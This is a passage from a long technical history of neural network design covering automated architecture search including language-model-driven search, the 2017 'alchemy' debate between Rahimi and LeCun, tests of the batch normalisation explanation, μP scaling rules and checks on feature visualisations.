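3. Score: it measures accuracy on 5,000 other images. The cube of this accuracy is the reward, R.
4. Update: it adjusts the controller's weights so that choices which led to high rewards become more probable.

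The update uses the average of this quantity over a batch of networks:

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log P(choice | earlier choices)

The sum runs over all the choices that made up one network. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the controller's weights to make a choice more likely, and b is a running average of earlier results. If recent networks have averaged 0.73 and a new one scores 0.80, R − b is +0.07, and the update makes every choice in that network a little more likely. If the new network scores 0.66 instead, the update makes its choices less likely.

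"Every choice" includes the bad ones, because the controller receives a single score for the whole network, which doesn't show whether the filters in layer 3 or the connections to layer 9 were responsible. It takes many networks to separate the good choices from the bad ones that happened to accompany them. This is still trial and error, though guided by earlier scores, and it takes a lot of computation. Even without the connections, the options above allow about 10²⁷ different 15-layer networks. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, gives the duration as two weeks, equivalent to about 31 years on a single processor.

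The best network from the search had an error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. DenseNet, a hand-designed network of the time, had an error of 3.74%, and a refined version had 3.46%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer of their network, which reduced its error to 3.65%. The controller had not proposed this change, and people already used the method of making a good network bigger. People had also decided where the pooling layers went, and had included ReLUs, batch normalisation and connections that skip layers in the search space from the start.

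One of the earlier designs that Zoph and Le's search found had 15 layers, many rectangular filters, and larger filters near the top. Removing all its skip connections raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%, and adding every possible one raised it slightly, to 5.56%. They did not explain why rectangular filters should suit small photographs, so another designer could copy the network but would learn little from it about how to design a new one.

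### The trouble with random search

A designer who uses 31 processor-years on a sophisticated search will want to know what a random search would have found. Zoph and Le made this comparison on their other task, predicting the next word in a collection of newspaper text called Penn Treebank, and the controller did better than random search. But other researchers often gave random search only a few tries, or made it train every candidate to the end, which made it easier to beat.

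Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search more fairly. Their program drew architectures at random, trained each for a short time, dropped the weaker ones and used the remaining computation on the rest. On CIFAR-10 it found a network with a test error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a successor to Zoph and Le's method that needs less computation. The results on Penn Treebank were also nearly equal, with random search scoring 56.4 and ENAS 56.3 (lower is better).

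Another method, DARTS, remained ahead of this simple baseline. DARTS gives each option an adjustable weight, so the program can shift gradually from one option to another even though a filter size or a stride can't change by a small step. Li and Talwalkar then added weight sharing to random search. In this technique, which DARTS and ENAS also used, all the candidates share one set of weights, so the program need not train each separately. With weight sharing, random search roughly matched DARTS on CIFAR-10 and gave the best result of any architecture search on Penn Treebank.

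They also looked at 12 papers that introduced new search methods at the main machine learning conferences since 2018. None provided all the code, settings and random seeds needed to reproduce its results exactly. Ten of the 12 reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single search. The best of many noisy results depends partly on luck, so small differences between such methods are very weak evidence that one is better.

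If random choices do this well, much of the performance must come from the list of options. Li and Talwalkar searched over small building blocks that a program repeats to form the whole network, using options that earlier researchers had found useful. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues had similarly found that a good architecture with random filters performed nearly as well as one with trained filters. In both cases, a person had made the most important choices before the program started.

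### Language models as designers

Since 2025, researchers have had language models run the whole loop, including coming up with ideas to try. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built one such system, ASI-ARCH, to redesign a component of language models. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a published linear attention design.

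In each round, a language model called the Researcher reads summaries of earlier experiments, along with notes that Xu and colleagues had distilled from about 100 papers. It proposes a change and writes the code. Another part of the system trains the new network and fixes errors in the program. The Analyzer, also a language model, compares the result with those of similar designs and writes an explanation that the Researcher can use later. The Researcher therefore gets written explanations as feedback, where Zoph and Le's controller got one number, and it can write any code instead of choosing from preset options.

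Xu and colleagues ran 1,773 experiments with small networks of 20 million weights. In 1,350 of them, the network beat DeltaNet by the system's own measures, which suggests that DeltaNet was not hard to beat at that size. They picked about 150 designs to test at 340 million weights and reported that 105 were state of the art. Here "state of the art" means that the designs beat DeltaNet and a later version of it, Gated DeltaNet, in Xu and colleagues' own test. The designs were trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is little for a language model.

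They trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion weights. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, for the best of the five and for three designs by people. The system had used the development tests during its search, but not the new ones.

| | Development tests | New tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
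| Best of the five | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

Xu and colleagues point out that their best design improves on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's improvement of 0.34. But most of that improvement is on the tests that had guided the search, where the design gained 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 on new tests. All five designs also trained between 18% and 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40% more memory, so the lead might have been even smaller if the models had been given equal computing time instead of equal data.

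A second comparison was with OpenEvolve, a general program that also uses a language model to improve code. Each system had 120 attempts. About 37% of ASI-ARCH's attempts produced a usable network, compared with 8% of OpenEvolve's, and ASI-ARCH's best network was better. Some of the difference between the best networks comes from the number of usable ones, since the best of about 45 will tend to beat the best of 10 even if the typical design is no better. Neither comparison was with random changes to DeltaNet, a control that is needed in light of Li and Talwalkar's work.

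### Whether the machine's explanations explain anything

Xu and colleagues say that the Analyzer lets the system improve by understanding "why" certain designs succeed. If so, ASI-ARCH would combine trial and error with an understanding of why its designs work. The Analyzer gets its explanations by comparing designs that differ in only a few parts, which Xu and colleagues describe as an approximate ablation study. This method has the same weakness as the comparison between AlexNet and its redesign, because several parts may differ at once.

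Some evidence suggests that the analyses help. A language model sorted the ideas in each design by origin and attributed 44.8% of those in the 105 best designs to earlier experiments, compared with 37.7% in the others. But these figures would also include parts reused only because they had scored well before, without any explanation of why they worked.

The search also did not speed up as the explanations accumulated. The number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues present as a strength because more computation reliably produces more discoveries. One might expect a designer who was coming to understand linear attention to need fewer attempts for each success over time, although the easy improvements may have run out at the same rate, which would hide such learning. In one of the shorter runs with a newer language model, the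 best score was the same after 100 results as after 20.

In the most interesting test, the system condensed what the 105 designs had in common into rules and applied them to three other families of networks. The rules were mostly about routing information along several paths and controlling the flow with gates. Average accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. Xu and colleagues think GLA gained most because its structure is closest to DeltaNet's. GLA also started as the weakest of the three, and the gain brought it roughly level with the others.

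So a prediction based on the rules held three times on new networks, though two of the gains are small and Xu and colleagues report only a selected variant for each family. That is more than Zoph and Le's controller could offer. It does not show that the explanations are correct, because a rule such as "add gates" may work for reasons other than the ones the Analyzer gave. A sharper test would have the Analyzer predict, before training, which of two new designs will do better, and compare its record with that of a system given only the scores.

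### Can enough trials replace understanding?

The case for trials is stronger than it was when Krizhevsky was retraining AlexNet in his bedroom. A search can find a good design without explaining why it works. If a share p of all designs is good, n random attempts include at least one with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one design in 500 is good, as in the mass screening by Pinto and colleagues, 1,773 attempts, as many as ASI-ARCH made, have a 97% chance of including one, compared with 12% for the number of runs Krizhevsky could fit into a year. Li and Talwalkar's results suggest that good designs are more common than that when the list of options is sensible. ASI-ARCH also used about 20,000 processor-hours, less than a tenth of what Zoph and Le used, though its processors were newer.

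An advocate of trials can add that a new architecture still has to be tested, even when there is an explanation for why it should work. Kaiming He and colleagues had to train their ResNets to find out whether they worked. An explanation can also be wrong without doing any harm, as GoogLeNet's may have been. On this view an explanation is a guess supported by plausible reasoning, and a machine that can test every guess doesn't need the reasoning.

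This argument is right about many design choices. Nobody needs a theory of why a layer should have 384 filters if a program can compare 20 numbers overnight. The first difficulty with applying it elsewhere is that only small trials have come to need little computing, and ASI-ARCH's results show how far small trials can mislead. Of the 105 designs, the one with the highest test score at 20 million weights (40.69%) scored 43.38% at 340 million, which was ordinary for the group. The design that scored highest at 340 million (44.58%) had scored 37.03% at the smaller size, barely above Gated DeltaNet's 36.60%. Part of this mismatch is noise, since the small networks answered only 3,500 questions, and chance alone shifts such a score by about 0.8 points. More questions would reduce the noise, but to find out whether a design's advantage survives at full size, a designer has to run a full-size trial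 or know why the design works.

Automated search is also limited by its list of options. A random search in 2015 over plain networks of different depths would have found, correctly, that 18 layers beat 34, and would have returned a shallow network. It could not have found shortcuts, because they were not on the list. Kaiming He and his colleagues arrived at theirs because they thought the result made no sense, which a program that only ranks scores cannot detect. This limit applies less to a system like ASI-ARCH, which can write new kinds of layer. By its developers' count, though, about half of its ideas came from the human literature and only a tenth were original, and the original share was even smaller among its best designs.

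Understanding why a design works makes it easier to predict whether it will transfer to new settings, though designs can also transfer without an explanation. Response normalisation improved AlexNet but was useless in VGG two years later, and designers could not have predicted this from the AlexNet result. From the argument for shortcuts, however, they could expect a benefit in networks too deep to train well, and the benefit appeared on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Zoph and Le's search on Penn Treebank produced a component that nobody could explain, yet it also improved a translation system tuned for a different component.

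Some design faults don't worsen a network's score, and may even improve it. A language model learns by predicting the next word. If a faulty design lets it see that word in advance, its training loss will be very low but the model will be useless. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues had the system discard any design whose loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's. At the larger size, they also changed later words in a text and checked that the network's outputs for earlier words stayed the same. The second check is better because it follows from how a language model has to work. The 10% rule depends only on the score, so it would also discard a real breakthrough of that size.

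## The dispute over machine learning as alchemy, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google told an audience at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy". Synced (2017), a technology news site, reported that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, fought back. Rahimi and his co-author Ben Recht shared Zeiler and Fergus's complaint about trial and error, but extended it from architectures to training methods. As a remedy, they proposed simple controlled experiments rather than Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of features.

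### The speech and its corrections

Rahimi gave the speech when he and Recht received an award for an older paper, "Random Features for Large-scale Kernel Machines". According to the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018), the comparison with alchemy means that researchers rely on more and more tricks that work well in practice but that they understand very poorly. The post adds that alchemists also seem to have made many useful discoveries.

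Rahimi did not deny that the tricks work. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that "alchemy is fine" for photo-sharing services, and reports his view that machine learning has become too important to society for slapdash development. He pointed out that alchemists also thought leeches were a good cure for diseases. People who know only that a method has worked so far can't tell which of their beliefs about it are wrong.

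A week later, Rahimi and Recht published *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) to clarify what they meant by rigour. They wrote that the most important part of rigour is better empiricism, not more mathematical theory. They complained that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work", and they wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run. They asked researchers to put more effort into justification without inventing less.

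Rahimi and Recht argue that designers adjust a network until gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss) can train it, and drop the designs that it can't train. The surviving networks therefore suit gradient descent, and a faster procedure may give worse results on new images. ResNet is a possible example, since its designers added shortcuts to a network that gradient descent had failed to train well. If they are right, nobody can explain why an architecture succeeds without considering how people train it.

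The addendum also corrects the speech. Rahimi had shown three cases in which gradient descent seemed unstable, and in one of them a change in how a program rounds numbers had wrecked the training. A colleague found the cause in a setting of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average v of the squared gradient g:

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

The setting β₂ is normally 0.999, so each step mixes a thousandth of the new value into v. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so new gradients no longer changed v. It stayed at its starting value of zero, and Adam divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug. The other two cases still stood. In those, just adding the same numbers in a different order had led gradient descent to very different solutions.

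Another colleague doubted an example in which gradient descent failed to settle at a minimum, because the problem's condition number was 10²⁰. The condition number compares the directions in which a problem is most and least sensitive, and a very high one can make almost any numerical method fail. Rahimi and Recht lowered it to 10⁵, saw similar behaviour, and published the code so that others could check. They had shown the rounding example on stage without the kind of check they were asking of others. When somebody did check it, an apparent mystery of deep learning turned out to have a simple cause.

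### LeCun's reply and Rahimi's answer

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's message insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventing new methods is also an important goal, and that inventions almost always come before their theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists left to themselves study simple things, and take on a complicated one only when it has become useful.

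LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. He wrote that the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, although in practice it did. They turned to methods with better theory and worse results, which he compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. His list of such methods includes "1957-style random feature methods", apparently a criticism of the paper that had just won the award. He concluded that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of the theory, he should work on it.

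Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, answered that a colleague had told him the same thing a year earlier, and that the task was too big for a small group. He also said the problem was one of pedagogy, not a lack of theory. He thought LeCun had probably become good at building deep networks by running more experiments than almost anyone, but that a newcomer can't learn from experiments somebody else has turned into intuition. Rahimi wanted people with that skill to pass on what they know as simple experiments and theorems. He agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the work.

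Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than LeCun's tone suggests. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same week, praises LeCun's points about tricks and theory but says he argued against claims Rahimi had not made. LeCun's history is a good argument against banning methods that lack a theory, but Rahimi and Recht did not want such a ban. Still, LeCun had reason to be wary. AlexNet's creators also remembered a conference rejecting his work because it used neural networks.

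LeCun and Rahimi disagreed about who should explain why a method works, and when. LeCun expected understanding to follow once a method's success had attracted enough theorists, and thought it unfair to blame the inventors in the meantime. Rahimi wanted inventors to run the explanatory experiments themselves, because other people were already building on their work.

The historical examples don't settle this. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, but that doesn't show how much sooner better engines would have come with the theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses steam engines and aeroplanes to argue for more theory. In its aeroplane example, people developed aeroplanes partly by trial and error, and this work helped to motivate aerodynamics, which then led to better aeroplanes. The street light analogy doesn't settle the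 question either. As Windows on Theory points out, starting where the light is good makes sense if you want to map the terrain and not just find your keys.

### What batch normalisation computes

Part of Rahimi's speech was about batch normalisation, which most deep networks, including ResNet, used by then. Batch normalisation is a good test case because it works, its inventors proposed an explanation for why, and other researchers later tested that explanation.

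Batch normalisation adjusts the responses of a network during training, using the average over a mini-batch (the group of images that the program processes before each change to the weights). For each feature map it computes

y = γ × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

where x is a response, and γ and β are two numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. Suppose a filter gives the responses 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four images. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation 2.24.

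| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Normalised | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| With γ = 2 and β = 1 | −1.68 | 0.11 | 1.89 | 3.68 |

If a change in an earlier layer doubles all four responses, their mean and standard deviation also double, so the normalised values stay the same. *Introduction to Computer Vision* explains that in a convolutional network, the mean covers every position in the feature map and every image in the batch. For a batch of 100 images and a 13 × 13 feature map, that is 16,900 responses.

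The last step lets the network undo the normalisation where that helps. VITALab (2017) notes that if γ equals the standard deviation of the original responses and β their mean, the formula returns those responses unchanged. After training, the program replaces the batch averages with fixed ones, because otherwise the label of one photograph would depend on which others were in the batch.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015). With it, a leading ImageNet classifier matched its original accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Averaging the predictions of several such networks gave a top-5 test error of 4.8%, lower than GoogLeNet's winning result in 2014 but higher than ResNet's in 2015.

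Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer has to learn from inputs that keep changing. Whenever training adjusts the early layers, the average and spread of their outputs change, so the later layers must adapt to these changes as well as learn their task. They called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that removing it speeds up training. The explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, the speedup should disappear when the shift is put back.

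### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested that prediction in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three copies of a VGG network on the small images of CIFAR-10: an ordinary one, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise changed the average and spread of the responses by different amounts at every training step, which made the inputs to each layer less stable than in the ordinary network.

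The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with plain batch normalisation, and both did much better than the ordinary network. Stable inputs therefore can't be the main reason the method works. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the ordinary network, it didn't train at all. A network with batch normalisation evidently tolerates unstable inputs that an ordinary network can't, and one likely reason is that the next normalisation step removes part of the disturbance.

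A defender of the 2015 explanation could reply that the average and spread are the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also tried a definition closer to what happens in training. A program computes a step for every layer and then moves all the layers at once. By the time the step for layer 5 takes effect, layers 1 to 4 have changed, and the step may no longer point the right way. The shift in layer 5 is then

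‖G − G′‖

where G is the gradient for layer 5 before the earlier layers move and G′ is the gradient after they have moved. If the explanation were right, batch normalisation should bring the two closer together. In the VGG networks it made little difference or drove them further apart. In a 25-layer network without ReLUs, the ordinary version had almost no shift, while in the version with batch normalisation G and G′ were nearly unrelated. That version still trained far better.

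Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the slope at one point is a better guide to the slope a little further on. A loss with a single weight w shows why that helps. If the loss is (k/2) × w², its slope is k × w, and k says how quickly the slope changes. Starting from w = 8 with a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent gives:

```
k = 1     8     4     2     1
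k = 5     8   -12    18   -27
```

On the gentle curve, the steps move towards the minimum at zero. On the steep curve, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the only way to prevent this is to use a smaller learning rate, which slows training. In the VGG networks, the gradient changed much less along its own direction with batch normalisation than without it, and early in training the difference was a factor of nearly 100.

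Other ways of rescaling the responses improved training about as much, even though they don't keep the average and spread stable, which is further evidence against the 2015 explanation. The case for smoothing is good but less direct. Santurkar and colleagues proved that batch normalisation smooths the loss under certain conditions, and they measured smoother losses in networks that trained faster, but these results alone don't show how much smoothing speeds up training.

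The old explanation is still taught. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains batch normalisation as a way to resolve internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) presents both accounts as complementary and describes the smoothing account as easier to test. It is hard to see how they can be complementary if batch normalisation sometimes increases the shift. The review of the method's effects in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) does report the noise experiment.

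LeCun could point out that engineers lost little by using batch normalisation before anyone understood it. ResNet's designers needed it to keep signals from fading, and they could use it without knowing why it helped. The explanation that led Ioffe and Szegedy to the method was probably wrong, so a false theory can be as useful as a true one for finding new methods.

Rahimi could reply that people repeated a guess as fact for three years, although they could have tested it in a simple experiment with a known network, a small dataset and some noise. An engineer who believed the guess would also have looked for improvements in the wrong place, by trying to make the inputs even more stable.

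*Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that newer networks increasingly use methods such as RMSNorm, which rescale responses without first subtracting the mean. Subtracting the mean also kept weights from drifting towards negative values, a side effect nobody had planned. Weights tend to drift this way when a network uses functions whose output is mostly positive, like the ReLU, so they are likely to drift again without that step. Whether the drift does harm is a separate question, but a designer who knows only the official reason for a component can't foresee everything that will change when it is removed.

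On the whole, the case of batch normalisation favours LeCun on invention and Rahimi on explanation. People built better networks with batch normalisation without understanding it. But its success made the explanation seem true and gave them no reason to test it.

### What reviewers reward

In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues followed the speech with a paper at another conference, in Vancouver. They argued that standards of evidence had perhaps not kept pace with results, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. According to Live Science, they recommended ablation studies of new methods and basic "sanity tests" on the results.

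Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four bad habits in research papers: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change produced a gain, using mathematics to impress, and using words loosely. Their main example of the first is batch normalisation. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that it reduces internal covariate shift, meaning changes in the distribution of responses, but never said how to measure such a change, so nobody could check the claim. A later paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

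The name also caused confusion. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, as when a classifier trained on daylight photographs has to label the same animals at dusk. Ioffe and Szegedy used the term for any change in the inputs. Lipton and Steinhardt make a similar complaint about "deconvolution", which properly means undoing a convolution. The complaint applies to Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, which does not recover the original image.

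They blame part of this on peer review, which rewards technical novelty. A researcher who gets better results by careful tuning may therefore present a new architecture as the cause. They cite a study by Melis and others, which found that several published improvements to language models came from better-tuned hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses before training, and not from the new architectures. With equal tuning, a design hardly altered since 1997 performed best.

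Trying more settings for a new design than for an older one can make the new design look better when it isn't. Suppose two designs are equally good, and the accuracy of a run varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the inventor of the new design tries 20 settings that make no real difference and reports the best result, but runs the older design only once, the new design will come out ahead by about 0.56 points on average. That is more than AlexNet gained from overlapping pooling.

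More theory alone would not fix this, because reviewers also reward theorems. An experienced colleague, describing how reviewing works, once told Lipton that his paper needed more equations. The paper that introduced Adam included a proof that the method converges for a simple class of problems, which doesn't include neural networks. The proof later turned out to be wrong, but Adam remained popular.

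Lipton and Steinhardt took some of their examples of these habits from their own papers and most from researchers they admire. They did not measure how common the habits are, and only speculated about whether they were spreading. Their paper therefore shows that the incentives can mislead even good researchers, but not how much of the literature is affected. They also warned that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

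### Filters from a formula

A theory can help a designer more directly if it supplies part of the network. The mathematicians Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat did this in the early 2010s with scattering networks, whose filters come from a formula and stay fixed. The filters are wavelets, short ripples of various widths and directions. Simon and colleagues note that many kinds of image and sound share statistical patterns that general-purpose wavelets can describe, which makes wavelets a reasonable choice for photographs.

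A scattering network applies the wavelets, takes the absolute value of each response, and averages. One row of pixels and the simple filter (−1, 1) are enough to show why:

```
pixels              responses                  average   average of absolute values

0 0 9 9 0 0 0 0     0  9  0 -9  0  0  0          0              2.57
0 0 0 9 9 0 0 0     0  0  9  0 -9  0  0          0              2.57
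```

The second row is the first row shifted by one pixel. A plain average loses the bright bar because the values at its two edges cancel. Taking absolute values first keeps the evidence of the edges, and the result is the same wherever the bar is. The network also applies wavelets to the absolute values before averaging them, to recover some of the detail that averaging removes, and repeats this for further layers.

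In Mallat's network, the designer knows what every layer does and why it is there. Mallat also proved that small shifts and distortions of an image change the output only slightly, whereas moving a photograph by one pixel can change a trained network's answer. But the theory covers only what nearly all images have in common, such as the fact that a small shift doesn't change what they show. A classifier on top still has to learn from examples how to tell a Pomeranian from an Afghan hound. The designer also has to decide how many widths, directions and layers to use.

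### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Theory has been more useful to builders of large networks in choosing hyperparameters, especially the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Trying many learning rates on a large network takes a great deal of compute. Searching on a small network takes much less, but in the usual set-up the best learning rate falls as networks get wider (have more units per layer), so the rate found on the small network does not apply to the large one.

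A training step that suits a narrow network is far too big for a wide one because each unit adds up many inputs. At the start of training, the weights are random and their contributions partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs instead of 100, it is typically ten times as large. The changes that training makes to the weights tend to push the total in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, here a hundredfold.

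The remedy is to write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and to work out from theory which exponent c keeps the effect of a step the same at every width. For a method such as Adam, which moves every weight by roughly the same amount, the argument above gives c = −1 for the middle layers. If 0.001 is best at a width of 100, the rule predicts 0.00001 at 10,000. A complete set of such rules, called μP (short for maximal update parameterisation), also covers the starting weights and the output layer.

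The theory behind μP came from studying networks of infinite width. Simon and colleagues explain that all the sensible ways of scaling such a network lead to one of two outcomes. In one, the features inside the network barely change during training and only the final output does. In the other, which μP produces, the features develop during training. Most tasks need learned features, which is the theoretical reason for using μP.

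Greg Yang and others showed in 2022 that learning rates carry over in this way. They trained language models of various widths, and under μP the best learning rate stayed nearly constant once the width was factored out. Tuning the learning rate on a small network can therefore save a lot of compute. A network with a tenth of the width has about a hundredth of the weights in its middle layers, so for the same number of training steps, 50 trials on it take about half as much compute as one run of the large network.

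Similar rules exist for other settings. With plain gradient descent, a designer who doubles the number of images per batch can keep training on nearly the same course by doubling the learning rate and halving the number of steps. With Adam and related methods, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

These rules meet the standard for understanding better than almost anything else in the history of these networks, because they predict the effect of a change before anyone trains the large network. But Simon and colleagues point out that the theory holds for infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well for real networks, though later work has begun to close the gap. Researchers have extended the rules to depth in two ways that lead to different trained networks, and it isn't yet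 clear which matters more. They have not yet settled how to extend the rules to other dimensions of size.

μP gives designers rules for setting up a larger version of a given architecture, but not for choosing the architecture. It may help with that choice indirectly. In the automated search by Xu and colleagues, the best small designs were often not the best at a larger size. If badly scaled learning rates cause some of these reversals, rules like μP would make small trials a better guide, except where a design's advantage depends on size itself.

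### The case for a scientific theory

Simon, Kunin and 12 other researchers published the fullest recent case for theory in April 2026. They agree with critics that people still find training methods largely by trial and error, that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that the training of large models is "more alchemy than science". But they believe a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is now taking shape.

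They start from the premise that nothing about a network is hidden. A researcher can record every weight, response and gradient, and can repeat an experiment as often as the budget allows, which is possible in few other sciences. The difficulty is complexity, which physicists have often dealt with by describing averages, as when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

They collect five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, infinitely large networks, simple laws for overall measurements, rules for hyperparameters such as μP, and behaviour that very different networks share. One of the laws, the edge of stability, follows from the single-weight example above, in which gradient descent overshoots further at each step whenever k is more than 2 divided by the learning rate. In real networks trained on all the data at once, the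 steepest curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches about that limit, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1, and then stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops at the limit, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

The best-known scaling laws describe how the loss on new data falls predictably as networks, datasets and computing budgets grow. If the loss is proportional to (computation)^−0.05, for instance, ten times the computation lowers it by 11%. Researchers find the exponent by fitting a curve to experimental results. No theory can yet predict it reliably for realistic networks, so the laws are useful for planning but don't explain why one design has a better curve than another.

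The fifth kind of evidence matters most for the design of architectures. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images when trained with the same computation, data and recipe. If many architectures perform similarly, that would explain why trial and error has worked so well for designers and why random search is so hard to beat. It would also make the reasons behind a particular filter size less important than Zeiler and Fergus supposed.

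Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that successful deep networks are recent, that far more people now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. This is a reason for patience, but not evidence that a theory will come. They have a stronger reply to the objection that language models are too complicated, which is that theories of small parts, such as μP, are already useful.

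Another objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do, so people need not work on a theory. The theory's proponents expect people and AI systems to make the breakthroughs together, and add that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can read. A sceptic might also say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that equations for its weights won't reveal it. The proponents accept that behaviour needs its own study. They compare their theory to physics, research on the internal features of networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology.

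The comparison with physics also limits what a designer can expect. A theory of averages may predict how a network's learning rate should change with its width, but its proponents do not want it to describe everything and expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. AlexNet, with its connections split to fit two graphics processors, might well be one of these. They hope that theorists will solve ten open problems within a decade, which is a fair test of the programme. One problem is to predict the exponents of the scaling laws without fitting them to experiments. Another is to find solvable models of deep networks that might help explain components such as shortcuts and normalisation layers, which designers have used since 2015.

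## Whether pictures of features can be trusted, 2014 to 2026

Rahimi and Recht wanted researchers to check explanations with simple controlled experiments. From about 2015, other researchers ran such experiments on the pictures of features that Zeiler and Fergus had proposed as a remedy for trial and error. These researchers tested whether a picture changes when someone selects a different unit or destroys what the network has learned, and whether the picture helps people predict what a unit will respond to.

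### How much comes from the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that a deconvnet picture resembles a small piece of the original photograph because it depends on the switches recorded from that photograph. They believed that the picture also weights each structure by its contribution to the response. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes the switches as extra information crucial to the method. So a picture may look like a dog because the unit responds to dogs, or just because the photograph showed one.

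Mahendran and Vedaldi separated these two influences in 2016. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and recorded what the backward pass takes from the forward pass, namely the switches and, for some methods, which units were active. Keeping this record fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active unit in a layer, from a randomly chosen unit, and from a random mixture of all the units. The three resulting pictures were nearly the same, especially for the output layer, although they should have differed if they described the units they started from. This held for the deconvnet, the plain gradient and a close relative of guided backpropagation.

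A gallery like Zeiler and Fergus's can hide this problem. They showed each feature map with the photographs that activated it most strongly, so the deconvnet pictures for two feature maps differed partly because the photographs did. The photographs alone give some information about the feature map, so the doubt is about what the deconvnet adds to them.

The pictures also seem to single out one region of a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that much of this effect comes from the architecture, because a unit in the fifth layer receives input from only part of the image. They saw a similar region when the network had random weights.

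The switches mattered less than the 2015 paper suggests. When Mahendran and Vedaldi put every value back in the centre of its pooling window, the object was still recognisable, as long as the method blocked both negative values and inactive units. The sharp outlines came mainly from blocking negative values during the backward pass, as Zeiler and Fergus's rule does.

In a further test, a program used the pictures to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs. The score was the area shared by the program's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area they covered together. The gradient scored 57.1%. The deconvnet scored 48.3%, barely above the 46.3% for a fixed blob used for every photograph. All these pictures started from the output layer, so the deconvnet could still be more informative at lower layers.

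### Why the photograph comes back

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained how a visualization method can reproduce a photograph without showing anything about the selected unit. Their argument starts with an untrained network, whose weights are random.

In a small example, four filters with the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) each respond to a patch of two pixels. A filter is active if its response is positive.

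```
patch     active filters       their sum     sum of all four

9  0      (1, 1)  (1, -1)        2  0             0  0
0  9      (1, 1)  (-1, 1)        0  2             0  0
9  9      (1, 1)                 1  1             0  0
```

The sum of the active filters is a faint copy of the patch, even though nobody trained these filters to represent anything. The sum resembles the patch because a filter is active only if its weights point roughly the same way as the pixels, and the other differences between active filters cancel.

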